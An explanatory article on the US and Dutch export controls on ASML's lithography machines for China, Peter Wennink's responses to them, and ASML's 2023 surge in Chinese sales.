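# Peter Wennink and ASML's handling of US and Dutch lithography export rules

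## What do the export rules stop ASML from selling to China?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. No other company makes the machines that the most advanced chips require. Peter Wennink joined ASML as finance chief in 1999, became chief executive in July 2013 and handed over to Christophe Fouquet in April 2024. During his last six years as chief executive, the United States and the Netherlands imposed most of today's limits on what ASML may sell to China.

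As of December 2026, ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, its most advanced type, to a Chinese customer. It needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship the better models of the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), to China. Its simpler machines need no Dutch licence. The rules treat these machines differently in large part because of their optics.

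### What the machines can print

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon covered in a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The light chemically changes the resist where it lands, and later steps etch the pattern into the material underneath. A finished chip has dozens of layers made this way.

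How fine the pattern can be follows from one formula:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the resist and the skill of the chipmaker's engineers. For a single exposure, it cannot physically fall below 0.25.

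Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, so these machines keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33. Even with a more relaxed k1 of 0.32, its smallest half-pitch is 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nanometres, because its wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than makes up for an aperture a quarter the size.

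Air and glass absorb this kind of light, so the machine runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a book by two Bloomberg journalists on the struggle over ASML, describes droplets of molten tin flying through that vacuum, and mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

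A chipmaker without EUV can still get below the 40-nanometre limit through multipatterning, or printing one layer in several exposures. The tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip needs lines roughly 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre, a half-pitch of 20 (the "7" is a trade name and no longer measures anything on the chip). Immersion DUV can print lines 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, so the chipmaker prints and etches every second line, recoats the wafer and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The resulting chips work but cost more to make, because each extra pass adds an exposure and more etching, cleaning and measuring, so the plant needs more machines for the same output and has more chances to ruin a wafer.

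The second set of lines must also align with the first, and engineers call the alignment error overlay. If the gaps are meant to be 20 nanometres wide, an error of 2.4 nanometres makes one gap 22.4 and the next 17.6, while an error of 1.5 makes them 21.5 and 18.5. Both error figures appear in the law. Multipatterning was China's only way to make advanced chips at home, as the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips (2023) pointed out. A Huawei phone launched that year reportedly used a 7-nanometre chip, well beyond the 14-nanometre level that the US government considered safe.

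### The EUV licence that lapsed

EUV machines needed an export licence long before the 2023 rules. They fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU copies the Wassenaar list into its own law, and the Dutch government decides whether to license Dutch exports.

In 2018 the Dutch government granted ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never named the customer, but press reports and Baazil and Koc identify it as SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker. Much of what is publicly known about the American response comes from a Reuters investigation by Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relies heavily on unnamed officials. US officials first looked for a legal way to block the $150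 million sale outright. They turned to the de minimis rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made product if its American content exceeds a set share of its value. That share was 25% for many high-tech goods going to China. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one of the sources, found that its American content was below the threshold.

The United States' only remaining option was to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. The two governments held at least four rounds of talks. Defence officials met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale when he visited the Netherlands that June.

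On 18 July 2019 Rutte went to the White House. Alper and colleagues reported that the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation and that Rutte received a classified report on what ASML's technology could do for China. They could not establish whether President Trump mentioned the sale himself. According to Baazil and Koc, the president's side warned the Dutch in the Cabinet Room that if the Netherlands made the wrong choice, the United States would cut off American parts, including the light source that Cymer makes in San Diego, and EUV production would stop. ASML had owned Cymer since 2013, but goods leaving California fall under US export law whoever owns the factory.

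The threat is best treated as well reported but without public documents behind it. The book's sources are anonymous, and ASML did not cooperate with it. However, the book states that it never rests an important revelation on one side of the negotiations alone, and the dependence on San Diego was real. It is also easy to see why Reuters could have missed the threat in 2020.

ASML's licence expired, unused, on 30 June 2019, eighteen days before Rutte met Trump, so the meeting cannot have caused the lapse, but it could have affected the renewal. Alper and colleagues found no new licence in the Dutch foreign ministry's public database during the eight weeks in which one would normally have followed, and they reported that the government decided against renewal shortly after the visit. The government had not formally refused, however. In January 2020 the ministry was still handling ASML's request,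 according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020), in which the ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, openly acknowledged the American campaign. For ASML, an unanswered application had the same effect as a refusal. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that no EUV machine had ever gone to China.

### From EUV to immersion DUV

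In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and then pressed its allies to adopt similar limits. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan ended in a deal on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg News' *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) described it as covering at least some of ASML's immersion machines, with no plan for a public announcement. In answer to reporters that day, Rutte said he doubted that any result would be very visible. The next day ASML (2023) confirmed only "steps" towards an agreement between governments, which still had to become law.

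The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced controls on the most advanced immersion DUV machines and on some equipment for depositing thin layers of material in a letter to the lower house on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She would have preferred to act through Wassenaar, but it works by consensus, Russia is a member, and she thought agreement unlikely. The Netherlands instead added the items to its own control list, which EU law allows member states to do on grounds of public security.

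The regulation appeared in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. Article 2 of the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) forbids the export of listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. For machines that use 193-nanometre light, the list sets two tests, and a machine needs a licence only if it meets both:

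- It can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller.
- Its overlay error is 1.50 nanometres or less, when the same machine prints both patterns.

The first test uses the resolution formula with k1 fixed at 0.25, so a machine needs a numerical aperture of at least 0.25 × 193 / 45, or 1.07, to come under the rule. No machine that works in air can reach that aperture, so only immersion machines meet the first test. The overlay test then limits the rule to the immersion machines best suited to multipatterning. ASML explained in Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures* that these are the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and every later immersion model.

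The models just below that line, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, stayed outside Dutch control. The US government wanted them covered too, at least where they might end up in plants making advanced chips, and this time it had a legal basis in the machines' American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, calculates a product's US share by dividing the value of its controlled US parts by the value of the whole product. A hypothetical €60 million machine with €6 million of controlled US parts has a US share of 10%, so under a 25% threshold US rules would not cover it. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut the threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, so any controlled US part was enough to bring such a machine under US rules. The bureau released the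 rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November.

The US rule applied only if the machine would be used to develop or produce advanced chips and the exporting country did not have the same equipment on its own control list. In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML initially interpreted the rule as affecting a limited number of Chinese plants, and Wennink told analysts that the NXT:1980 was off limits to "a handful of fabs". After further talks with US officials, ASML maintained that view in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), which also disclosed that the Dutch government had withdrawn part of a licence for newer models.

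For ten months, the Dutch government controlled exports of the NXT:2000i and above, while the US government controlled some sales of the models below. The Dutch government then used the exception in the American rule, under which the zero threshold no longer applied to machines once they were on a Dutch list. On 6 September 2024 it published the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) in the Staatscourant, which added immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres to the Dutch list from the next day. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change, and for the company's finances it may have been one. But the legal scope grew, because the American rule had covered sales to advanced plants, whereas the Dutch one covers every NXT:1970i and 1980i exported outside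 the EU, whatever the buyer makes with it.

The US revised its own export rules in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to some foreign equipment because it was made with American technology, but exempted exports from the Netherlands. The zero threshold remains under a new code, but the bureau now applies it only to plants making advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. These changes make little difference to ASML's immersion machines while they remain on a Dutch list.

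The Dutch list has grown since. Since 1 April 2025, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) has also required exporters to have a licence for add-ons that raise the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more, for some measuring and inspection equipment, and for software that optimises DUV masks. Even a 1% gain matters to a plant that uses multipatterning, because exposing the same layer several times leaves it short of machine hours, and a faster machine recovers some of them.

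The latest change to take effect, on 15 November 2025, moved the top class of immersion machines (the NXT:2000i and later models) from the Dutch list to the EU's, so the licence requirement for them now applies across the EU. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) adjusted Dutch law to match and left the NXT:1970i and 1980i under the national regulation. Little changed for ASML because Dutch customs converted the existing licences.

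| Date | Rule | Machines | Licensing government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Wassenaar and EU control lists | EUV | Netherlands |
| 27 January 2023 | US-Dutch-Japanese deal, no legal force by itself | Some immersion DUV | None yet |
| 8 March 2023 | Dutch announcement | Most advanced immersion DUV | None yet |
| 1 September 2023 | 2023 Dutch regulation | NXT:2000i and later | Netherlands |
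| 17 November 2023 | US de minimis threshold of zero | NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced-chip plants | United States |
| 7 September 2024 | Amended Dutch regulation | NXT:1970i and 1980i, for any buyer outside the EU | Netherlands |
| 1 April 2025 | Amended Dutch regulation | Add-ons that speed up the immersion machines above | Netherlands |
| 15 November 2025 | EU control list | NXT:2000i and later | Netherlands |

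### What a licence requirement means in practice

None of the Dutch rules in the table bans a sale to China. The 2023 regulation does not mention China, and the government described the policy as country-neutral. When the Government of the Netherlands widened the list in 2024, it said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban".

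That is legally correct, but it seems to conflict with reports that the Netherlands agreed in the January 2023 deal to *prevent* sales of some immersion machines to China. Both can be true, because a government that must approve each sale can also decline to approve any. The SMIC order is the clearest example. Under the same licence requirement, the government said yes in 2018 and then, with no change in the law, gave no answer for years.

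Schreinemacher's letter of March 2023 gives the fullest public account of how the government decides whether to allow a sale. Officials ask whether the sale would endanger any of three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. They consider the product and its capabilities, the end user and the destination country. On its face, the aim of technological leadership would allow them to refuse a sale even to a civilian firm with no military ties.

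To get a licence, ASML has to name the recipient, the end user and the final destination, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions, mostly to make sure that the machine goes where it should and is used as the buyer said it would be. The minister can also withdraw a licence, and one of the grounds in the Staatscourant text is national foreign and security policy, so ASML can lose a licence without having broken any rule.

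It is much harder to find out how often the government refuses a licence, and to whom, because it does not discuss individual cases. It expected about 24 applications at the start of the 2023 regime and 20 a year after that. For the 2024 addition, it expected another nine at the start and five a year after that. Those numbers are small, but they count applications rather than machines, and the licence that the government partly withdrew around the end of 2023 covered two models and several customers.

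During the ten months when the United States licensed the NXT:1970i and 1980i, its Bureau of Industry and Security promised to review applications case by case unless its end-use rules already required a licence. Where they did, a stricter policy applied. That policy covered the production of advanced chips in China, which was the only use that brought these two models under US law.

Some members of Congress think the current arrangement is too loose. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, complained to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping certain DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). A bipartisan bill from the same month, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on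 selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, Stanciuc reported. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment directly. The 2023 American rule did not apply to machines on the Dutch control list. The bill would keep that exemption only if the Dutch list was as strict as the American one.

The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Supporters hope to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December. The Dutch cabinet is preparing in case the measure passes.

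## How did Wennink respond to the restrictions?

Wennink publicly accepted that governments decide where ASML may sell its machines, but he lobbied to keep the restrictions narrow. He thought they were unfair, likely to push China into building its own machines, and risky for the world's supply of ordinary chips. He became blunter after he left ASML in April 2024, but his arguments hardly changed.

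### Complying and lobbying, 2019 to 2023

When its EUV licence lapsed in June 2019, ASML asked the Dutch government for a new one and shipped nothing while the request went unanswered. Wennink seems to have been less patient in private. *Klem tussen Amerika en China*, an episode of the podcast Betrouwbare Bronnen about Baazil and Koc's book, covers his conduct from 2019 onwards. Its summary says he wanted to protect ASML's monopoly, earn enough to pay for the next generation of machines and keep politicians out as far as possible. It also says he made the windows of the prime minister's office rattle and insulted his hosts at the White House. The summary gives no dates or quotations, and the book relies on anonymous sources, so this is fair evidence that he pushed hard, but it doesn't reliably show what he asked for.

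In January 2023, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were closing their deal on immersion DUV, Wennink said that ASML had no representatives at the talks because they were "geopolitical, not geobusiness" (Meyer, 2023, *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese*). But he said the company was "definitely part of the discussion", and that its job was to make sure people understood how the industry works. After news of the deal broke, ASML said it would keep telling the authorities how any proposed rule might affect the global supply chain.

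Wennink told the Dutch radio station BNR in July 2024 that he had lobbied where possible to keep the restrictions from becoming too tight, according to Reuters' *Former ASML CEO says US-China chip fight will continue* (2024). He had also complained to high-ranking Chinese politicians when he felt that China was not respecting ASML's intellectual property.

The company's formal statements were much milder. On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government announced controls on the "most advanced" immersion machines without giving ASML an exact definition. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, contains no protest. ASML said it would apply for licences and expected no material effect on its 2023 outlook or its longer-term scenarios. It interpreted "most advanced" as the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model, which it had called "critical immersion" in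 a presentation to investors the previous November.

The regulation of 30 June drew the line exactly there, as ASML confirmed in its statement on the final text. Lobbying may have helped, but the newer machines' smaller overlay error was also a good technical reason to draw it there, so the match alone does not prove that ASML influenced the decision. Any victory lasted less than five months, because in November 2023 the American rules began to cover the two models just below the line, for plants making advanced chips.

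Wennink was fairly open about ASML's interest. He told analysts in January 2023 that the chip industry was splitting into blocs, as governments tightened export controls and paid for plants at home. He said this was positive for ASML on balance, "but that's a bit selfish". A less efficient industry with more plants needs more lithography machines, and Meyer put ASML's waiting list at about two years. So although Wennink plainly wanted to keep China as a customer, he was not simply defending next year's revenue when he objected to the controls.

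### The complaint about American companies

In an interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2022, a week after a report that the Dutch government had agreed to join the American controls, Wennink argued that the burden was unfair. "ASML has already sacrificed," he said, according to van Gerven's *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question*. American companies could sell Chinese customers chips made with EUV machines, while ASML could not sell them the machines.

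He also thought American toolmakers had made money from the EUV ban. Without EUV, SMIC had to rely more on multipatterning, and US firms are the main suppliers of the etching and deposition machines this requires.

This second point describes the period from 2019 to the autumn of 2022 well, but it was already out of date when he made it. The US controls of October 2022 required American toolmakers to get a licence to supply Chinese plants making advanced chips, the plants that depend most on multipatterning. Those toolmakers were losing existing customers, while ASML had lost the chance to sell a machine it had never shipped to China and at that point could still sell its whole immersion range there.

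His point about chips has held up better. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, noted that China was still importing considerable quantities of 3- and 4-nanometre chips (Nieuws.nl, *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod*, 2026). Chipmakers have no alternative to ASML's EUV machines for chips that advanced, so chips made on those machines do reach China.

The usual American reply is that chips and chipmaking machines are different kinds of exports. A government that regrets selling chips can stop the next shipment, but a machine already sold can keep producing them for years. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, relied on this distinction when he and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, announced the MATCH Act. Kim said in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that controlling advanced chips was critical, but that China must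 also not gain the means to make them. This distinction answers the charge of inconsistency but not Wennink's complaint about who pays.

The bill's sponsors also complain of unfairness, but their complaint is the reverse of Wennink's. Ricketts said that US restrictions on chipmaking equipment were stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last", and his office added that allied firms were filling the gap. This complaint fits ASML poorly, because no American company makes immersion lithography machines. It fits Japan's Tokyo Electron better, which competes with American firms in etching and deposition. Still, the sponsors openly promise to remove a competitive disadvantage for US firms, so Wennink had reason to think that commercial interests were mixed in with the security case.

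### Would China build its own machines?

In early 2023, Wennink also warned that the controls could backfire by eventually pushing Beijing to develop its own advanced chipmaking machines, according to Bloomberg's *How ASML's big bet on China turned into headaches over data thefts*. ASML still holds this view. Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cited Reuters. He also thought the Chinese might speed up their illegal copying of Western technology, Nieuws.nl reported.

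By late 2026 there was evidence of a Chinese effort to build EUV machines. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes press reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine by taking apart older machines and studying the components. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody had published supporting evidence by the end of July.

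A prototype is still a long way from a machine that a chip plant can run day and night. Gilli and colleagues argue that physical access to a machine can speed up learning about its parts and reveal some design choices. It cannot provide the experience of making thousands of interdependent processes work together, the supplier relationships or the ability to keep the machine running. As of July 2026 they saw no alternative to ASML's machines for chips at 5 nanometres and below. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips do not contradict this, because SMIC made them on older DUV equipment of the kind ASML sells.

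It is harder to say whether the controls caused the Chinese effort, but they must have strengthened the incentive. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse local machine. If it can no longer do so, the local supplier gains a customer that will help it fix the machine's faults.

China still wanted ASML's technology even when the company was willing to sell it machines. According to Bloomberg, ASML's lawyers argued in court that former employees had stolen its secrets in "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government", although the company publicly played down any link to espionage. This was in a decade when China grew from a negligible customer into ASML's third-largest market. Sales can even help copyists by putting more machines within reach of people who want to take them apart.

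Wennink was probably right that the controls would lead China to build its own machines sooner, but the size of this effect is unknown, and he gave no date for his prediction. Supporters of the controls can accept that China will "eventually" build its own machines and still want the controls, because they aim to delay Chinese chipmaking. His warning would defeat their case only if the controls brought that day forward by more than they held back Chinese chipmaking in the meantime. The evidence so far does not show that. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, but by a method that Gilli and colleagues describe as difficult to scale.

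### Ordinary chips and military ones

In January 2023 Wennink warned that a broad ban on DUV machines could disrupt supply chains for PCs, cars, smartphones and energy infrastructure. Most chips are mature chips, made with older and cheaper processes. Cars, household appliances and power equipment mainly use these chips, and China makes large numbers of them.

That broad ban did not come. The first Dutch rule, issued in 2023, did not cover the less advanced immersion machines, and ASML said that March that customers making mainly mature chips were "well served" by them. Wennink's warning was therefore a weak argument against that rule, and events under the rule could not show whether he was right.

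The American security case has mostly concerned advanced chips. According to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, US officials argued in 2018 and 2019 that such chips could end up in highly advanced weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) focuses instead on artificial intelligence, which it describes as transforming military affairs. It names five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and describes their work on advanced chips as especially important for Military-Civil Fusion, China's policy of developing civilian and military technology together. Mature chips also have military uses, such as in the tanks and rocket systems Meyer mentioned.

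The same NXT:1980i can print a mature chip in single exposures or help make a 7-nanometre one through multipatterning, so a rule that depends on what the buyer makes is only as effective as the government's knowledge of the buyer. Ricketts thinks this approach has failed because Beijing "easily bypasses" rules on named companies by using front companies. He wants to ban exports of the most important tools to all of China.

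Wennink's objection is much stronger against a rule that broad. The bill would cut off every plant that the five companies run, whatever it makes. Its countrywide controls exempt existing plants owned and operated by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern, but a new Chinese plant making only chips for washing machines would still be unable to buy an immersion machine.

### "Ideology"

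In July 2024, three months after leaving ASML, Wennink told BNR that the discussions about the restrictions were not about facts, content, numbers or data, "but on the basis of ideology". At the time, the United States was trying to stop ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China. Wennink said that a company has to balance the interests of everyone who depends on it, and that after 30 years of having customers and staff in China "you also have obligations". He suspected that people in Washington had sometimes taken him for a friend of China, but he called himself a friend of his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. He expected the dispute to last for decades.

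Wennink's frustration is understandable, because the report that helped persuade Rutte in 2019 was classified and ASML could hardly argue with it. But "ideology" is too dismissive a word for the American position. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip showed that immersion machines could take China further than the US government thought safe. The Netherlands and Japan also cited national security for their own 2023 rules, although neither named a target country, according to *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023) from the Polish think tank OSW. A government can accept all of Wennink's facts about the industry and still decide that the military risk matters more than the lost sales.

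### The MATCH Act and Wennink's complaint about Europe

Ricketts and Kim introduced their bill in the Senate on 13 April 2026. The House version already had ten original cosponsors, five from each party, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026).

The bill starts with diplomacy, which is described in its text as the best and most sustainable path. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments would have to list the equipment and Chinese plants it covers. Allies would have 150 days to comply, and the departments could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country taking concrete steps to comply. If an ally missed its deadline, any American content would bring an item under US rules. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the Dutch government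 would have until late May 2027, or late August with the full extension.

As of 5 December the bill is not yet law, but it has come close. By July lawmakers planned to fold it and two other China bills into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defence package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

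Faisal reported that negotiators have also softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. This may be a smaller concession than it sounds, because the April text also provided for servicing licences, but with a policy of refusing them. The change will help ASML only if US officials are willing to grant the licences.

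JPMorgan's analysts estimate that the law could leave ASML's revenue 10% lower than projected and its earnings per share about 12% lower (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the bank seems to expect the company to keep a good part of that business or replace it elsewhere, a milder outcome than the complete loss that trade minister Sjoerdsma has raised.

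Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington in June. In November he told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", Quell reported. The Dutch parliament has since written to US lawmakers, arguing that they risk undermining the technological lead they want to protect, and prime minister Rob Jetten has called the proposal "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

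The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objects that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official said in a Taiwanese report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), that the White House has answered European complaints by describing the MATCH Act as an initiative of Congress. As part of ASML's objection, Dassen complained that the Americans now want to restrict technology that is eleven years old.

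Wennink this time blamed Europe, in remarks on the podcast De Atlantische Blik that ANP's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) reported on 30 November. He said that the United States had understood ASML's strategic importance about ten years ago, before the Netherlands or the rest of Europe did, and that European governments should have used much more of their political weight to protect the company. He thought they could have told the Americans to keep their hands off ASML without using it against anyone. He called it a European company with German, Belgian, Swedish, French and English technology.

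That list leaves out the United States, which had leverage over ASML because the company's machines used American parts. Europe might still have bargained harder as a bloc. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, had already argued that American pressure on ASML was a European problem and not just a Dutch one. But Europe would have been bargaining with a country that could stop EUV production. Wennink's complaint is also hard to reconcile with how he ran ASML, if Betrouwbare Bronnen is right that he tried to keep politicians out of its affairs.

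## Why did Chinese orders surge in 2023, and what did the rules cost ASML?

Chinese customers bought about €6.4 billion of machines from ASML in 2023, nearly three times as much as the year before. ASML had received most of the orders in 2022 or earlier, so the surge was mainly in deliveries. Wennink estimated that the new rules would have blocked 10% to 15% of those sales, or up to about €1 billion. His estimate excludes the EUV machines that ASML might have sold in China, and nobody knows how many that would have been.

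### Chinese sales in 2023

ASML publishes China's share of its system sales, which cover machines but not servicing or upgrades. The market research firm TrendForce listed 8%, 24% and 46% for the first three quarters of 2023, and Counterpoint Research gave 39% for the fourth and 29% for the year. The euro amounts below are those rounded shares multiplied by the system sales in ASML's *Q2 2023 financial results* (2023) and its later reports.

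| Period | All system sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €15.4 billion | 15% | €2.3 billion |
| Q1 2023 | €5.3 billion | 8% | €0.4 billion |
| Q2 2023 | €5.6 billion | 24% | €1.3 billion |
| Q3 2023 | €5.3 billion | 46% | €2.4 billion |
| Q4 2023 | €5.7 billion | 39% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | €21.9 billion | 29% | €6.4 billion |

Measuring from the first quarter exaggerates the rise, because China's 8% share that quarter was only about half its share in 2022. But sales to China still grew by about €4.1 billion over the full year. Since Chinese customers could not buy EUV machines, they spent nearly all of this money on DUV. ASML (2024) reported that its DUV sales grew by 60% in 2023 to €12.3 billion, an increase of roughly €4.6 billion, so without China its DUV business would hardly have grown.

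Chinese customs data show the same surge. Imports of lithography machines rose more than fivefold between July and November 2023, to $3.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *US officials pressured ASML to cancel shipments of high-end chipmaking gear* (2024). In December, imports from the Netherlands alone reached $1.1 billion, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg article carried by the freight magazine AJOT. That percentage exaggerates any last-minute rush because imports in December 2022 were very low. The December 2023 figure was roughly 50% above the July-to-November average of about $740 million a month.

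### Old orders or stockpiling?

On a call with analysts on 18 October 2023, Wennink said that ASML had booked most of that year's Chinese shipments in 2022 (ASML, 2023). For two years, worldwide demand had exceeded what ASML could make, and Chinese customers had received "significantly less than 50%" of what they ordered. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed their deliveries in 2023, ASML sent the machines to China, where most of the waiting customers had already paid a large part of the price. He said the machines were for mature chips and for "mid-critical" ones, which are one step more demanding. At ASML's press conference in January 2024, finance chief Roger Dassen said ASML had earlier filled between 40% and 50% of Chinese orders.

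Suppose, as an invented example, that ASML makes 100 machines a year. Over two years, Chinese customers order 60 and receive 24, a fill rate of 40%. China's share of sales is 12% in this period, and 36 Chinese orders are still open. In the third year, customers elsewhere want only 64 machines, so ASML can fill all 36 open orders. China's share triples to 36%, although no Chinese customer has ordered anything new.

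Old orders could have covered most or all of the €6.4 billion that ASML delivered to China in 2023. If the €2.3 billion it sold there in 2022 met 40% to 50% of that year's demand, €2.3 billion to €3.5 billion in orders went unfilled. A similar shortfall in 2021 would bring the total to between €4.6 billion and €6.9 billion.

The other explanation is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling. The first Dutch rule took effect in September 2023, but ASML had licences to ship some of the listed machines that year and expected none for 2024, so the practical deadline was 31 December. The article in AJOT describes Chinese companies rushing to buy before then. It also describes ASML turning to China because demand elsewhere was weak, which is half of Wennink's explanation, so the two accounts differ mostly on why Chinese customers wanted the machines.

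The order dates only partly support Wennink. Orders placed in 2022 could not have been a response to a Dutch rule announced in March 2023. But Chinese chipmakers had been unable to get EUV machines since 2019, and the American controls of October 2022 gave them good reason to expect more restrictions. Wennink did not say how many of the 2022 orders came before that October.

Chinese customers also kept placing new orders. The backlog left over from 2021 and 2022 explains ASML's 2023 sales to China well, but it can't account for all of the 2024 sales. Wennink said on the October call that China still made up about 20% of ASML's backlog of more than €35 billion, or about €7 billion. ASML delivered €2.2 billion of machines to China in the fourth quarter, which left about €4.8 billion, and then sold China about €9 billion of machines in 2024. At least roughly €4 billion of the 2024 sales must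 therefore have come from orders placed after September 2023.

The machine types are stronger evidence against a rush to beat the deadline. Buyers in a rush should have mostly ordered the models that were about to become unavailable. By Wennink's estimate, those models made up at most 15% of the year's system sales to China, or about €0.95 billion. Even if all of them were bought to beat the deadline, they would explain less than a quarter of the €4.1 billion increase. This calculation relies on ASML's own figure, and the type of machine does not show how the buyer will use it.

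A rush to beat a deadline should also be followed by a slump, but sales to China did not slump in 2024. Wennink had told analysts that he did not expect China to repeat its 2023 volume. China's share was 47%, or about €2.8 billion, in the third quarter of 2024, according to ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025), and about 41% for the whole year.

This evidence doesn't rule out a broader kind of stockpiling, in which Chinese chipmakers bought machines they could still get because they feared the next rule would cover those too. The fear was reasonable, because the NXT:1970i and 1980i did go onto the Dutch list in September 2024. In October 2025, when ASML was expecting Chinese sales to fall sharply, Dassen rejected the stockpiling explanation and called the fall a normalisation, according to GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown*.

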